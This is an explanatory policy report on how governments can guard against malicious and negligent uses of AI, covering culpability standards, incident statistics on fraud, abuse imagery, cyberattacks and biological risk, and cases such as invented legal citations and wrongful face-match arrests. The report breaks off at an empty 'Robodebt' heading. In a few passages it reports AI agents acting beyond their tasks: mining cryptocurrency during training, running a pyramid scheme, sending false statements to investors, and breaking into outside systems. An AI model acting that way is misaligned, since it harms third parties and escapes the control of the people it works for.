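# Government guardrails against malicious and negligent uses of AI: what an effective regime would need to cover

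## What do "malicious use", "negligent use" and "guardrail" mean?

Government guardrails on artificial intelligence (AI) are legal rules and official powers meant to prevent or limit harm from AI, or to hold someone responsible for it. They deal with two kinds of conduct. Malicious use is using AI while intending harm or knowing it will follow, as when a fraudster clones a voice to steal money. Negligent use is building, deploying or using AI without the care a reasonable person would take, so that harm follows. For example, a lawyer who files court papers citing cases that a chatbot made up may unintentionally damage a client's case.

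"Malicious use" and "negligent use" both describe how people behave. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review supported by some thirty governments, instead sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and the wider effects of mass adoption. A malfunction is a system's failure to work as its developer or user intended, whether or not anyone was careless. A company can test a system carefully and still release one that malfunctions, and a hospital can be negligent with a system that works exactly as designed, by using it for something it wasn't designed to do.

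AI engineers use "guardrail" for the filters and training that make a model refuse certain requests. Politicians use it for regulation, which is the sense that matters for government. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) object to the metaphor because a roadside barrier is fixed, can be built only where the route is already known, and needs no attention once it is up. They prefer "leashes", rules that require companies to manage their risks and maintain human oversight but let them choose how. Their objection applies to rigid, detailed rules, but legislators use "guardrail" broadly enough to include a duty to manage risk.

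### The technology and the people around it

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and has no single intended use. The same model can draft a wedding speech, repair a computer program and explain a lease, because its makers trained it on huge and varied data instead of writing instructions for each task. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

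Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and let people use the model over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues point out that its maker cannot recall it after release. People can also remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring.

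An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, with little step-by-step human direction. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes an agent in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) that chooses a holiday destination, books the flights within a budget and may negotiate over the room with the hotel's agent, whereas a chatbot would only suggest a holiday. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but according to European Commission guidance, its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them.

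Debates about who is responsible for harm from AI usually involve four roles. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, and a father asks it how much fever medicine to give his daughter. The company that trained the underlying model and made it available is the developer. The pharmacy is the deployer because it made the system part of its own service. The father is the user. If the answer is wrong and the girl falls ill, she is a third party, someone harmed who neither built, deployed nor used the system.

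Real supply chains are longer than this. The Law Commission counts seven steps, from gathering data to monitoring the finished system, and a different firm may carry out each one. The pharmacy may have bought its chatbot from a software company that adapted somebody else's model. Statutes also define the roles differently. The AI Act uses "provider" for the developer and for an organisation that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name, so a pharmacy with an own-brand chatbot might be both provider and deployer. The father is neither, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

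### The ladder of states of mind

Criminal law grades wrongdoing largely by what was in the person's mind. The tidiest scheme, with four levels, is in the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews twenty-five states whose provisions show its influence. One is Pennsylvania, whose *General requirements of culpability* (Pennsylvania General Assembly) sets out the same four levels but uses "intentionally" instead of "purposely". The code was partly an attempt to get rid of words such as "maliciously", which, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains, had no fixed meaning. "Malicious use" is therefore a useful policy label but too vague for a statute, which has to specify the state of mind required.

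In an invented example of how the levels work, a model produces thirty seconds of audio in which a young woman's voice says she has crashed the car and needs money at once.

- **Purpose.** A person acts purposely when causing the result is their conscious object. A fraudster plays the clip down the phone to the woman's father to get his savings. This is ordinary fraud.
- **Knowledge.** A person acts knowingly when aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. A prankster plays the clip to the father on a live stream. He is after laughs, but he knows the man will be terrified.
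- **Recklessness.** A person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", where doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A bank's trainer makes the clip, with the woman's consent, for a course on spotting fraud, and leaves it in a public web folder. A colleague warns him that criminals have been taking files from that folder. He shrugs, and a fraudster uses the clip on the father.
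- **Negligence.** The trainer gets no warning and never thinks about who might download the file, though a reasonable person in his job would have seen the danger. He should have been aware of the risk and was not.
- **Blameless accident.** The trainer keeps the clip on a protected drive and plays it once, in a closed classroom. The father, early to collect his daughter, hears it through the door, runs for help and breaks his wrist on the stairs. Nobody did anything wrong.

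The audio is identical in all five cases, and the request to the model might be too. A case becomes a crime or an accident because of the plans and precautions of the people involved, and a filter inside the model has little information about these. A ban on cloned voices would stop the trainer as well as the fraudster. A law against using them to deceive would spare the trainer, but a prosecutor would need evidence of deceit beyond the clip itself. Any test for misuse has to handle the same problem with computer code, since a hospital's security team and a gang of extortionists can both ask for a program that scans a network for weak points.

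The phrase "malicious or negligent" gives too little attention to recklessness. A company might release a model unchanged even though its own tests show that the model gives real help to burglars. The company does not want burglaries, but it has done something worse than overlook a danger. Whether it was reckless would depend on how large the risk was and what justified taking it.

The level of fault also affects whether someone is liable. Under the *Model Penal Code*, when a statute does not specify a state of mind, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, so carelessness is a crime only where the legislature has made it one. Even then, the code requires a gross departure from reasonable care. A civil claim for compensation needs only an ordinary failure to take reasonable care where the law imposes a duty to do so, though what counts as reasonable care for an AI company is a large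 question in itself. Someone who strongly suspects a fact and avoids finding out can still be treated as knowing it, because the code counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the contrary. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm whether or not they were careless.

### Harm that no person intended

In each version of the cloned-voice story, a person decided what to do with the clip, but an AI agent can take the harmful step by itself. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an autonomous system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products win more business, and it starts sending them without any employee reading them first. Under English law, it is an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly in order to draw people into certain investments. The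 company did not know of any particular lie, so a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness by showing that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and unreasonably took it. That might be hard if the system had done well in its tests.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme and hired people online to do the physical work. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime. The hired helpers may not have known about the scheme, and no court can convict the agent because it is not a legal person. Krook calls this a responsibility gap. Nobody in this example was "malicious", and someone was "negligent" only if they skipped a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken.

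The size of the gap depends on the branch of law. Krook's analysis concerns criminal intent, and a person without intent can still be negligent. In civil law, even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, and the victim need not show that anyone foresaw exactly how the harm would happen. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. An injury of this kind is foreseeable whenever a robot shares a room with a child. But if the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution, it hasn't breached its duty, and the family may recover nothing in negligence. The Commission adds that such gaps are not unique to AI, because the law already leaves some harms with no one to blame, and the issue is whether a particular gap is tolerable.

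Practising lawyers tend to be less worried. Matthew Lavy led the drafting of *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026. The Law Gazette reported his argument that, in practice, somebody has decided to use AI for a purpose, and that decision is usually the cause of the harm. His argument gets stronger as examples of agents breaking rules accumulate. Krook cites an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during its training, though its task did not call for it. A business that has read such reports will find it harder to claim that it never imagined an agent breaking the rules. But deciding to deploy an agent is lawful in itself, and a court still needs a reason to treat that decision as careless.

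### Where a government can act, and with what

A government can act at four points. Before release, it can require tests or forbid a product. The AI Act calls the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets its requirements "conformity assessment". The government can also control who may use a model, for instance by requiring identity checks for the most dangerous functions. During use, it can make companies watch for problems, report them and correct them. The Act distinguishes withdrawal, which keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from recall, which takes it back from deployers or disables it. After harm occurs, the government can prosecute, impose fines and order compensation.

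The technology affects how well a guardrail works at each point. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people have copies on their own machines, so ordering the developer to recall or monitor them achieves little. AI agents leave less time to intervene during use, because they can do damage before a human steps in.

At each point the choice is among five main tools, and each one rests on an assumption about what the government knows.

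| Tool | What it does | What it assumes the government knows |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids a product or practice | Which conduct is harmful enough to forbid, and how to describe it without catching harmless conduct |
| Duty | Requires someone to take care, or to take particular steps | Who is able to prevent the harm and, if the rule lists steps, which steps work |
| Licence | Forbids an activity until an official approves it | How to tell a safe applicant from an unsafe one before anything has gone wrong |
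| Disclosure | Makes companies hand over or publish information | Which questions to ask, and who can make use of the answers |
| Liability | Makes those responsible pay or face punishment after harm | Little in advance, but afterwards a court must be able to establish who caused what |

Detailed bans and duties require the most knowledge from the officials who write them. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a rule against using race as a variable in AI tools. The rule may fail because a model can infer race from postal codes, and it may stop a developer from checking whether its own model discriminates. They accept that a fixed test suits a narrow product, such as AI-assisted braking in a car. For general-purpose models, they want the law to require risk management and leave the details to the company. This reduces what officials must know when they write the rule, but inspectors will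 need some of that knowledge later to judge whether a company's risk management is good enough.

### The law that already applies

Existing law already covers some malicious and negligent uses of AI. Fraud with a cloned voice is still fraud, and the definitions in the *Model Penal Code* depend on the defendant's state of mind, whatever tool the defendant used. On the civil side, the UK taskforce concluded that England does not need a special liability regime for AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), a summary for technology lawyers, lists contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation among the areas of law that can deal with disputes over these harms. Careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Makers of task-specific applications will often owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable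 steps to avoid harming others. Developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability when the harm comes from a use they could not foresee, although the law firm Pinsent Masons concludes from the taskforce's statement that a developer's exposure grows as its system does more without human input.

The statement does not bind the courts. It covers only unintended harm, and Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that it excludes data protection and the use of AI by public authorities. According to the statement, strict product liability in England generally applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, which leaves out most software that people use online. The girl in the pharmacy example would have to prove that someone was careless, whereas a child hurt by a defective robot might not have to.

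A legislature has to decide what to add to existing law. Private law works mainly after the harm and depends on a victim who can identify a defendant and afford to sue. It gives no official the power to examine a model before its release. Criminal law can punish a fraudster only if the police can find him. Neither helps much when the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

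## What harm do people do with AI on purpose?

Official statistics on the harm people do with AI are patchy, so researchers rely on incident databases, compiled largely from news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of these databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. Malicious actors and misuse account for 3,828 of them, or 43%. Of those cases, 1,706 have no recorded organisation that provided or deployed the AI. For example, a newspaper can report that a caller cloned a daughter's voice even if nobody knows which company's software he used.

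Editors choose the incidents in two of the databases. The third belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and groups news reports into events. It supplied 6,129 of the total. The researchers removed OECD entries in which no harm occurred or AI played no part, merged duplicates, and counted a continuing episode and its later lawsuits as one incident. A language model then sorted every incident into one of 24 types of risk and gave a quotation to support each label. On a sample of 100, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

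Sorting errors therefore matter less than which incidents get into the databases. Journalists write more about large, English-speaking companies, and they cannot write about a crime that nobody reports. They are also more likely to cover a faked video of a president than a pensioner's lost savings. One entry may represent a single phone call or a campaign with thousands of victims. The 43% is a share of the incidents that attracted attention, and the share of actual harm could be quite different.

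Companies rarely report AI incidents to their investors. Firms listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies with filings both before and after the event, and the companies had reported 33 of them, fewer than 2%. Only 8% of the matched incidents involved malicious use, and a company might have told a regulator in private, so the finding does not directly measure how much misuse companies hide. But it is consistent with companies having little incentive to disclose harm that falls on others. When a swindler runs fake advertisements on a social network, for example, the people who fall for them lose the money, and the network's investors may never notice.

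### What AI adds

Fraud, forgery and blackmail are older than computers. To judge whether AI needs its own guardrails, a government has to know AI's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose a swindler who stole £50,000 a year by telephone starts cloning voices and steals £80,000 a year. AI played a part in the whole £80,000, but its marginal harm is £30,000. If banks then use AI to stop some of his transfers, the net harm is smaller.

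Researchers cannot observe how much a scammer would have stolen without AI, so they have to estimate it. They can compare trends before and after a tool appeared, or run an experiment in which only some people get the tool. The estimate helps show whether a rule about voice cloning would prevent much harm that fraud law does not.

### Sexual images and child abuse material

The adults in faked sexual images are overwhelmingly women. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The true figure may be higher, since a person may never learn that such an image exists. "Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, mostly target women, and schools have reported pupils using them on classmates. In early 2026, users also had Grok, a general-purpose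 chatbot, undress photographs of real people.

Some of the best counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts find abuse material online and work to have it removed. The IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Video grew fastest, from 13 AI videos found in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Of the 2025 videos, 2,230 were in the most severe category under UK law. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025. Where analysts recorded age and sex, 98% of the images showed girls.

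AI-generated imagery appears in a small share of the child sexual abuse reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) confirms. The charity's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193 the year before. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds in 2025, so about one in 640 contained such material. A single report can cover many images, but most of the abuse material online still comes from cameras.

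American figures look far more alarming, and for a time they misled people. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports from technology companies and the public, received nearly half a million AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. According to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, some 380,000 of them came from Amazon, which had scanned its AI training data and found known photographs of real victims. None of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page now counts more than 400,000 reports for the whole of 2025, which evidently leaves out most of Amazon's. Of these, about 182,000 concern users who made or possessed AI abuse material, tried to make it, or used AI on an existing abuse file. More than 200,000 contain too little information to show what the AI did. NCMEC's *The Work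 Never Stops* (2026) puts all reports of child sexual exploitation in 2025 at 21.3 million.

AI's share of the total is a poor guide to how much risk AI adds here. Before AI tools, making a convincing fake took skill and hours of work with editing software. Now a teenager can make one from a classmate's holiday photograph, and a child can become a victim without ever having met an abuser. In Britain, children made 420 reports to a removal service in the first half of 2026 about images they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software. It is harder to explain the jump from 13 videos to 3,440 in the same way, although that increase may partly reflect where analysts looked.

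Police can often find the offender. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom AI-generated material directly victimised in 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life. However, investigators are most likely to solve cases in which the child has been identified. Blackmailers who threaten to publish a fake are harder to find because they are typically strangers. Companies could also make reported files easier to sort by marking more of the AI-generated ones. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in reports had marked just over 11,000.

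### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's annual report on internet crime included a section on AI for the first time in its edition covering 2025. The FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Americans made more than a million complaints in total and reported losses of $20.9 billion, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. AI was therefore involved in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion to internet crime of all kinds, more than people in their thirties and forties combined.

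An AI-related complaint involved about $40,000 on average, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which tend to be expensive, account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, so the higher average does not show that AI doubles what a criminal can steal. That $632 million is a small share of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams overall, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

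The FBI told The Register, in remarks quoted by Shadow AI Watch, that it identifies AI cases from victims' statements and keywords in their complaints. It added that the real number could be higher, since a victim who mistook a cloned voice for her son's may never mention AI. A keyword search could also overcount by including a scheme that merely advertised an "AI" trading robot.

The marginal risk could thus be well below $893 million, because some of these criminals would have stolen the money anyway, or above it, because so many victims never realise that AI was used. Criminals did very well with older methods. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, attributes $3 billion of the 2025 losses to business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a boss or supplier and needs only a plausible email. AI makes the deception easier and more convincing. In one experiment that Bengio and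 colleagues describe, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. A criminal who once needed a good mimic for a single call can now make calls all day in anyone's voice.

Investigators struggle to trace synthetic audio or video to its creator, especially if he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, and victims are often too embarrassed to report the crime. The FBI's totals are for complaints, not arrests or convictions. The payment may be a better lead than the recording, which suggests a role for banks and telephone companies as well as AI developers.

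### Cyberattacks

In November 2025 an AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for the important decisions. Bengio and colleagues cite this as a sign of how far automation had come, but as of February 2026 they knew of no real attack that a general-purpose system had carried out from start to finish. Agents have since broken into outside systems without anyone telling them to, which is more a problem of responsibility than of malice.

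Attacks on companies are rising, but it is unclear how much of the rise AI caused. Security firms recorded 32% more identity-based attacks (those that use stolen or faked credentials) in the first half of 2025, and an 87% rise over a year in ransomware attacks (which lock a victim's files until the victim pays) on industrial organisations. Better detection may account for some of the increase. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, where criminals openly use it. They consider its contribution to the theft of data and passwords limited and probably secondary to other causes. They also think some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without AI.

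So far, AI has mainly made existing methods faster and cheaper. The estimate rests on data from 2024 and 2025, and models have become much better at software since. Defenders also benefit from this progress. In a US government competition, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and software owners can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Whether the marginal risk rises or falls depends partly on which side gets the tools first and which side acts faster on what they find. Defenders may be slower because an organisation such as a hospital has to test a repair before relying on it in patient care, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

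The victims are organisations and the people who depend on them, such as customers whose records a gang puts up for sale. A developer that runs its own model can notice suspicious requests and close the account, so it sometimes learns of an attack before the victim does. Identifying the account is only a first step, because the attacker may work for a foreign state. If the attacker runs an open-weight model offline, the developer cannot see the requests or cut off access.

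### Biological and chemical weapons

One successful biological attack could kill a great many people, so counting past incidents is little help in judging the risk. The evidence has to come from testing AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that one model outperformed 94% of specialists on questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. But an exam is a poor imitation of laboratory work, where cells die for no obvious reason and a beginner doesn't know what to ask.

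*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory test of whether AI models help novices do biology. The study randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The participants then worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received no instructions on method and had to work out which materials they needed. The assessors did not know which group each sample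 came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group tended to do somewhat better on individual tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although this difference was not statistically significant either. AI users also got further through the intermediate steps. The researchers later pooled the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (substantial help).

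The range is wide because few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that AI makes no difference.

Other features of the trial could make it overstate or understate the risk. The organisers provided a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up, and they simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and would probably learn to use the models better. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a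 worst-case estimate. They tested the models of mid-2025, which are now several generations old.

Developers have been more cautious about their own products. During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards against biological or chemical misuse. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI did so without definitive evidence that the danger was real. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for biological or chemical weapons, which covers existing types. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

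These judgements are consistent with the trial. Hong and colleagues measured how much the models helped an average beginner, while a developer deciding on safeguards asks whether it can rule out serious help to anyone. The models of 2025 probably added only modestly to the risk from a novice working alone. No comparable public trial has tested the models of late 2026, or people who already have some training. Chemical weapons have received even less attention, and in both fields secrecy laws and weapons treaties limit what researchers may test or publish. Punishment is a weak safeguard, since the police might well find the attacker far too late to prevent the harm.

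### Political deception and surveillance

AI can change people's minds, at least in a laboratory. In one study in Bengio and colleagues' review, people shifted their answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, and by 9 after talking to another person. In another, a short exchange with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs.

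Swaying voters in an election is harder than persuading volunteers in an experiment, because a propagandist has to reach the voters, compete for their attention and shift opinions they have held for years. State-linked groups certainly use AI to produce propaganda, but evidence of real effects remains limited. So far AI has added to the supply of cheap material, and there is no good measure of how many votes that material has changed. The harm to individuals is easier to see, since a fabricated recording can ruin a candidate's reputation whether or not it changes the result.

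Developers have caught some influence operations through the accounts the organisers used, and can close those accounts. But the organisers may be in a country that will never prosecute them, or may work for its government. Voters have little chance of a remedy. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had failed to disclose the relevant type of risk in 62 of 64 matched incidents of disinformation or surveillance. They attribute this to the harms falling on the public at large, which leaves few individuals with a claim that could cost the company money.

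The study groups surveillance with disinformation, so it has no separate count of either. Surveillance is probably the worst-measured harm, since it works best when its targets don't know about it. AI adds to the harm by saving labour. A police state that wanted to read everyone's messages once needed an enormous staff, and software can now do much of their work. Software can also help a jealous husband follow every conversation his wife has, which he wouldn't have had time to do himself.

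The husband is a private citizen, so ordinary law can punish him if his wife discovers what he is doing. A security agency may be easy to identify, but the government that would have to restrain it also employs it, and may have made the practice legal. Guardrails against state surveillance therefore depend on courts and legislatures that can restrain the executive.

### Why one threshold cannot serve for everything

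People use AI to make fake sexual images and commit fraud every day. A single case can devastate a person or a family, and there are so many cases that the total harm is large. An AI-assisted biological attack may never happen, but one could do more damage than all the other misuses combined. The harm from cyberattacks ranges from a stolen password to the shutdown of a hospital.

Many laws apply only above some threshold, and the choice of threshold determines which of these harms they cover. For example, a rule might take effect only when a model contributes to $500 million of damage in a single event. AI fraud would almost never trigger it, even if the yearly total doubled, because the average loss is about $40,000 per complaint. A rule that took effect after a thousand complaints would cover fraud in just over two weeks, but it would make no sense for engineered pandemics.

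Counting past events doesn't work for rare harms. Suppose an attack that kills a million people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, and AI doubles that chance. AI then adds a thousand deaths a year on average, but the chance of a decade without an attack falls only from 99% to 98%. An official who waited for attacks to accumulate would very probably see none in either case, and so couldn't tell whether AI had increased the danger.

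Everyday and catastrophic harms need different standards of proof. Fraud produces thousands of cases a year, so a government can try a rule, watch the complaints and adjust. With biological weapons, even a careful trial of 153 people could not rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances of success, and a legislature that insisted on statistical significance might wait a long time for it. Requiring laboratory trials of every AI product would be wasteful, because they are no use for assessing a voice-cloning app. Regulating only frontier models would miss nudify apps, which don't need them. For everyday harms, a sensible trigger for regulation is what a product does and how many people complain about it. For catastrophic harms, the trigger has to be something officials can measure before there are victims, such as how much a model improves a novice's lab work.

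## What harm comes from careless use of AI?

Malicious use accounts for 43% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected. The other 5,173 did not all involve carelessness, and nobody has a comparable count of negligent use, because incident databases record what an AI system did but rarely whether anyone skipped a precaution. The best evidence comes from courts and public inquiries, which can make people explain what they knew and what they checked. These proceedings are slow and cover only the harms that somebody had the means to pursue.

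Developers can be careless, as families allege in lawsuits over deaths and violence linked to chatbots. People who rely on a finished system can also be careless, even when it works as its makers expected.

### Lawyers who cited cases that never happened

A language model can produce a realistic citation to a court decision that does not exist, an error known as a hallucination. In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, and filed a brief that cited at least six invented decisions. They blamed their failure to find the decisions on a research subscription with poor coverage of federal cases, but that failure was a reason to doubt that the decisions existed. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the two stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.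 Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists a $5,000 fine against the lawyers and their firm. The judge also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

By 2026, not knowing that AI can invent facts was a poor excuse for failing to check its work. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in New Mexico, took on the appeal of Oscar Sandoval, who is serving life for murder. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case papers, expecting "a bulletproof summary", and filed a brief containing testimony from witnesses who did not exist. He could have found the problem by comparing the summary with the transcript. In September the state's supreme court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him for disciplinary investigation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT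 use in murder conviction appeal*. Aarons called it an honest mistake and said he had not understood how much AI could invent, and one justice asked him whether he watched the news. Sandoval now has a public defender, and his appeal was still pending when the court fined Aarons.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who maintains the database of AI hallucinations in legal filings, had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. He logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline he attributes mostly to better AI models. He doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. But the database can't be used to measure how often people file invented material, because it includes only cases in which a court noticed.

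The totals also include many people who aren't lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October and found that people representing themselves accounted for 885 of them. Reasonable care means something different for a tenant who can't afford a lawyer than for a professional. Lawyers appeared in 587 entries, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. Among lawyers' cases with a monetary penalty, including awards of the other side's legal fees, the median was $3,000 and the largest about $110,000. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and the European Court of Human Rights has banned a Romanian lawyer over an error-ridden submission (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*). Several American judges have said that promptly admitting the error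 would have earned a lighter penalty.

Lawyers still need to check the output of specialist AI tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research systems hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though those systems look up real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer still has to read the case, since a real decision may not support the argument.

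A user can also be careless with a tool that does exactly what he asks. In an English assault case, a police officer uploaded interviews with the victim's mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it for a victim statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make the judge weep. The Court of Appeal upheld the offender's four-year sentence but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The officer meant to influence the sentence, so his conduct borders on something worse than carelessness. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays this case from a Guardian report. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which searched published judgments and shared its results with the newspaper, found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

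### A face match and a predicted recovery date

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Police had a still from the shop's dim security video run through face-recognition software, which matched it to an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. The match report was marked, in capital letters, as an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest. A detective then showed six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor, who picked Williams although she had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the video. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about thirty hours.

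The contractor's choice added very little to the software's match. Software that searches a large database for a similar face will tend to find an innocent person who resembles the thief, and someone comparing photographs with the same video is likely to choose that person too. Police needed evidence that didn't depend on his appearance, such as proof that he had been near the shop. They also had reason to distrust the software's match for Williams, who is Black. Three weeks before his arrest, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had reported that many algorithms produced false matches far more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

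Prosecutors dropped the charge. In 2024 Detroit settled his lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. The city had already repeated the mistake in February 2023, when its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face match and a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the security footage did not look pregnant. By January 2025 The Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States. There may be many more, because police reports often leave out the software's role.

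Predictions about people's health raise a similar problem. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went into a nursing facility. His insurer, UnitedHealth, stopped paying after a few weeks, and his family paid for his care until he died the following year. Their lawsuit, the best-known of its kind, alleges that UnitedHealth relied on nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care, and overrode doctors' judgement. It also alleges that about nine in ten appeals against such refusals succeeded, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth disputes the allegations.

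UnitedHealth says that the program guides care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The nine-in-ten figure is not the program's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if most appeals succeeded, UnitedHealth would have had good reason to check the refusals that nobody had challenged.

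In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot had told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

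### Robodebt

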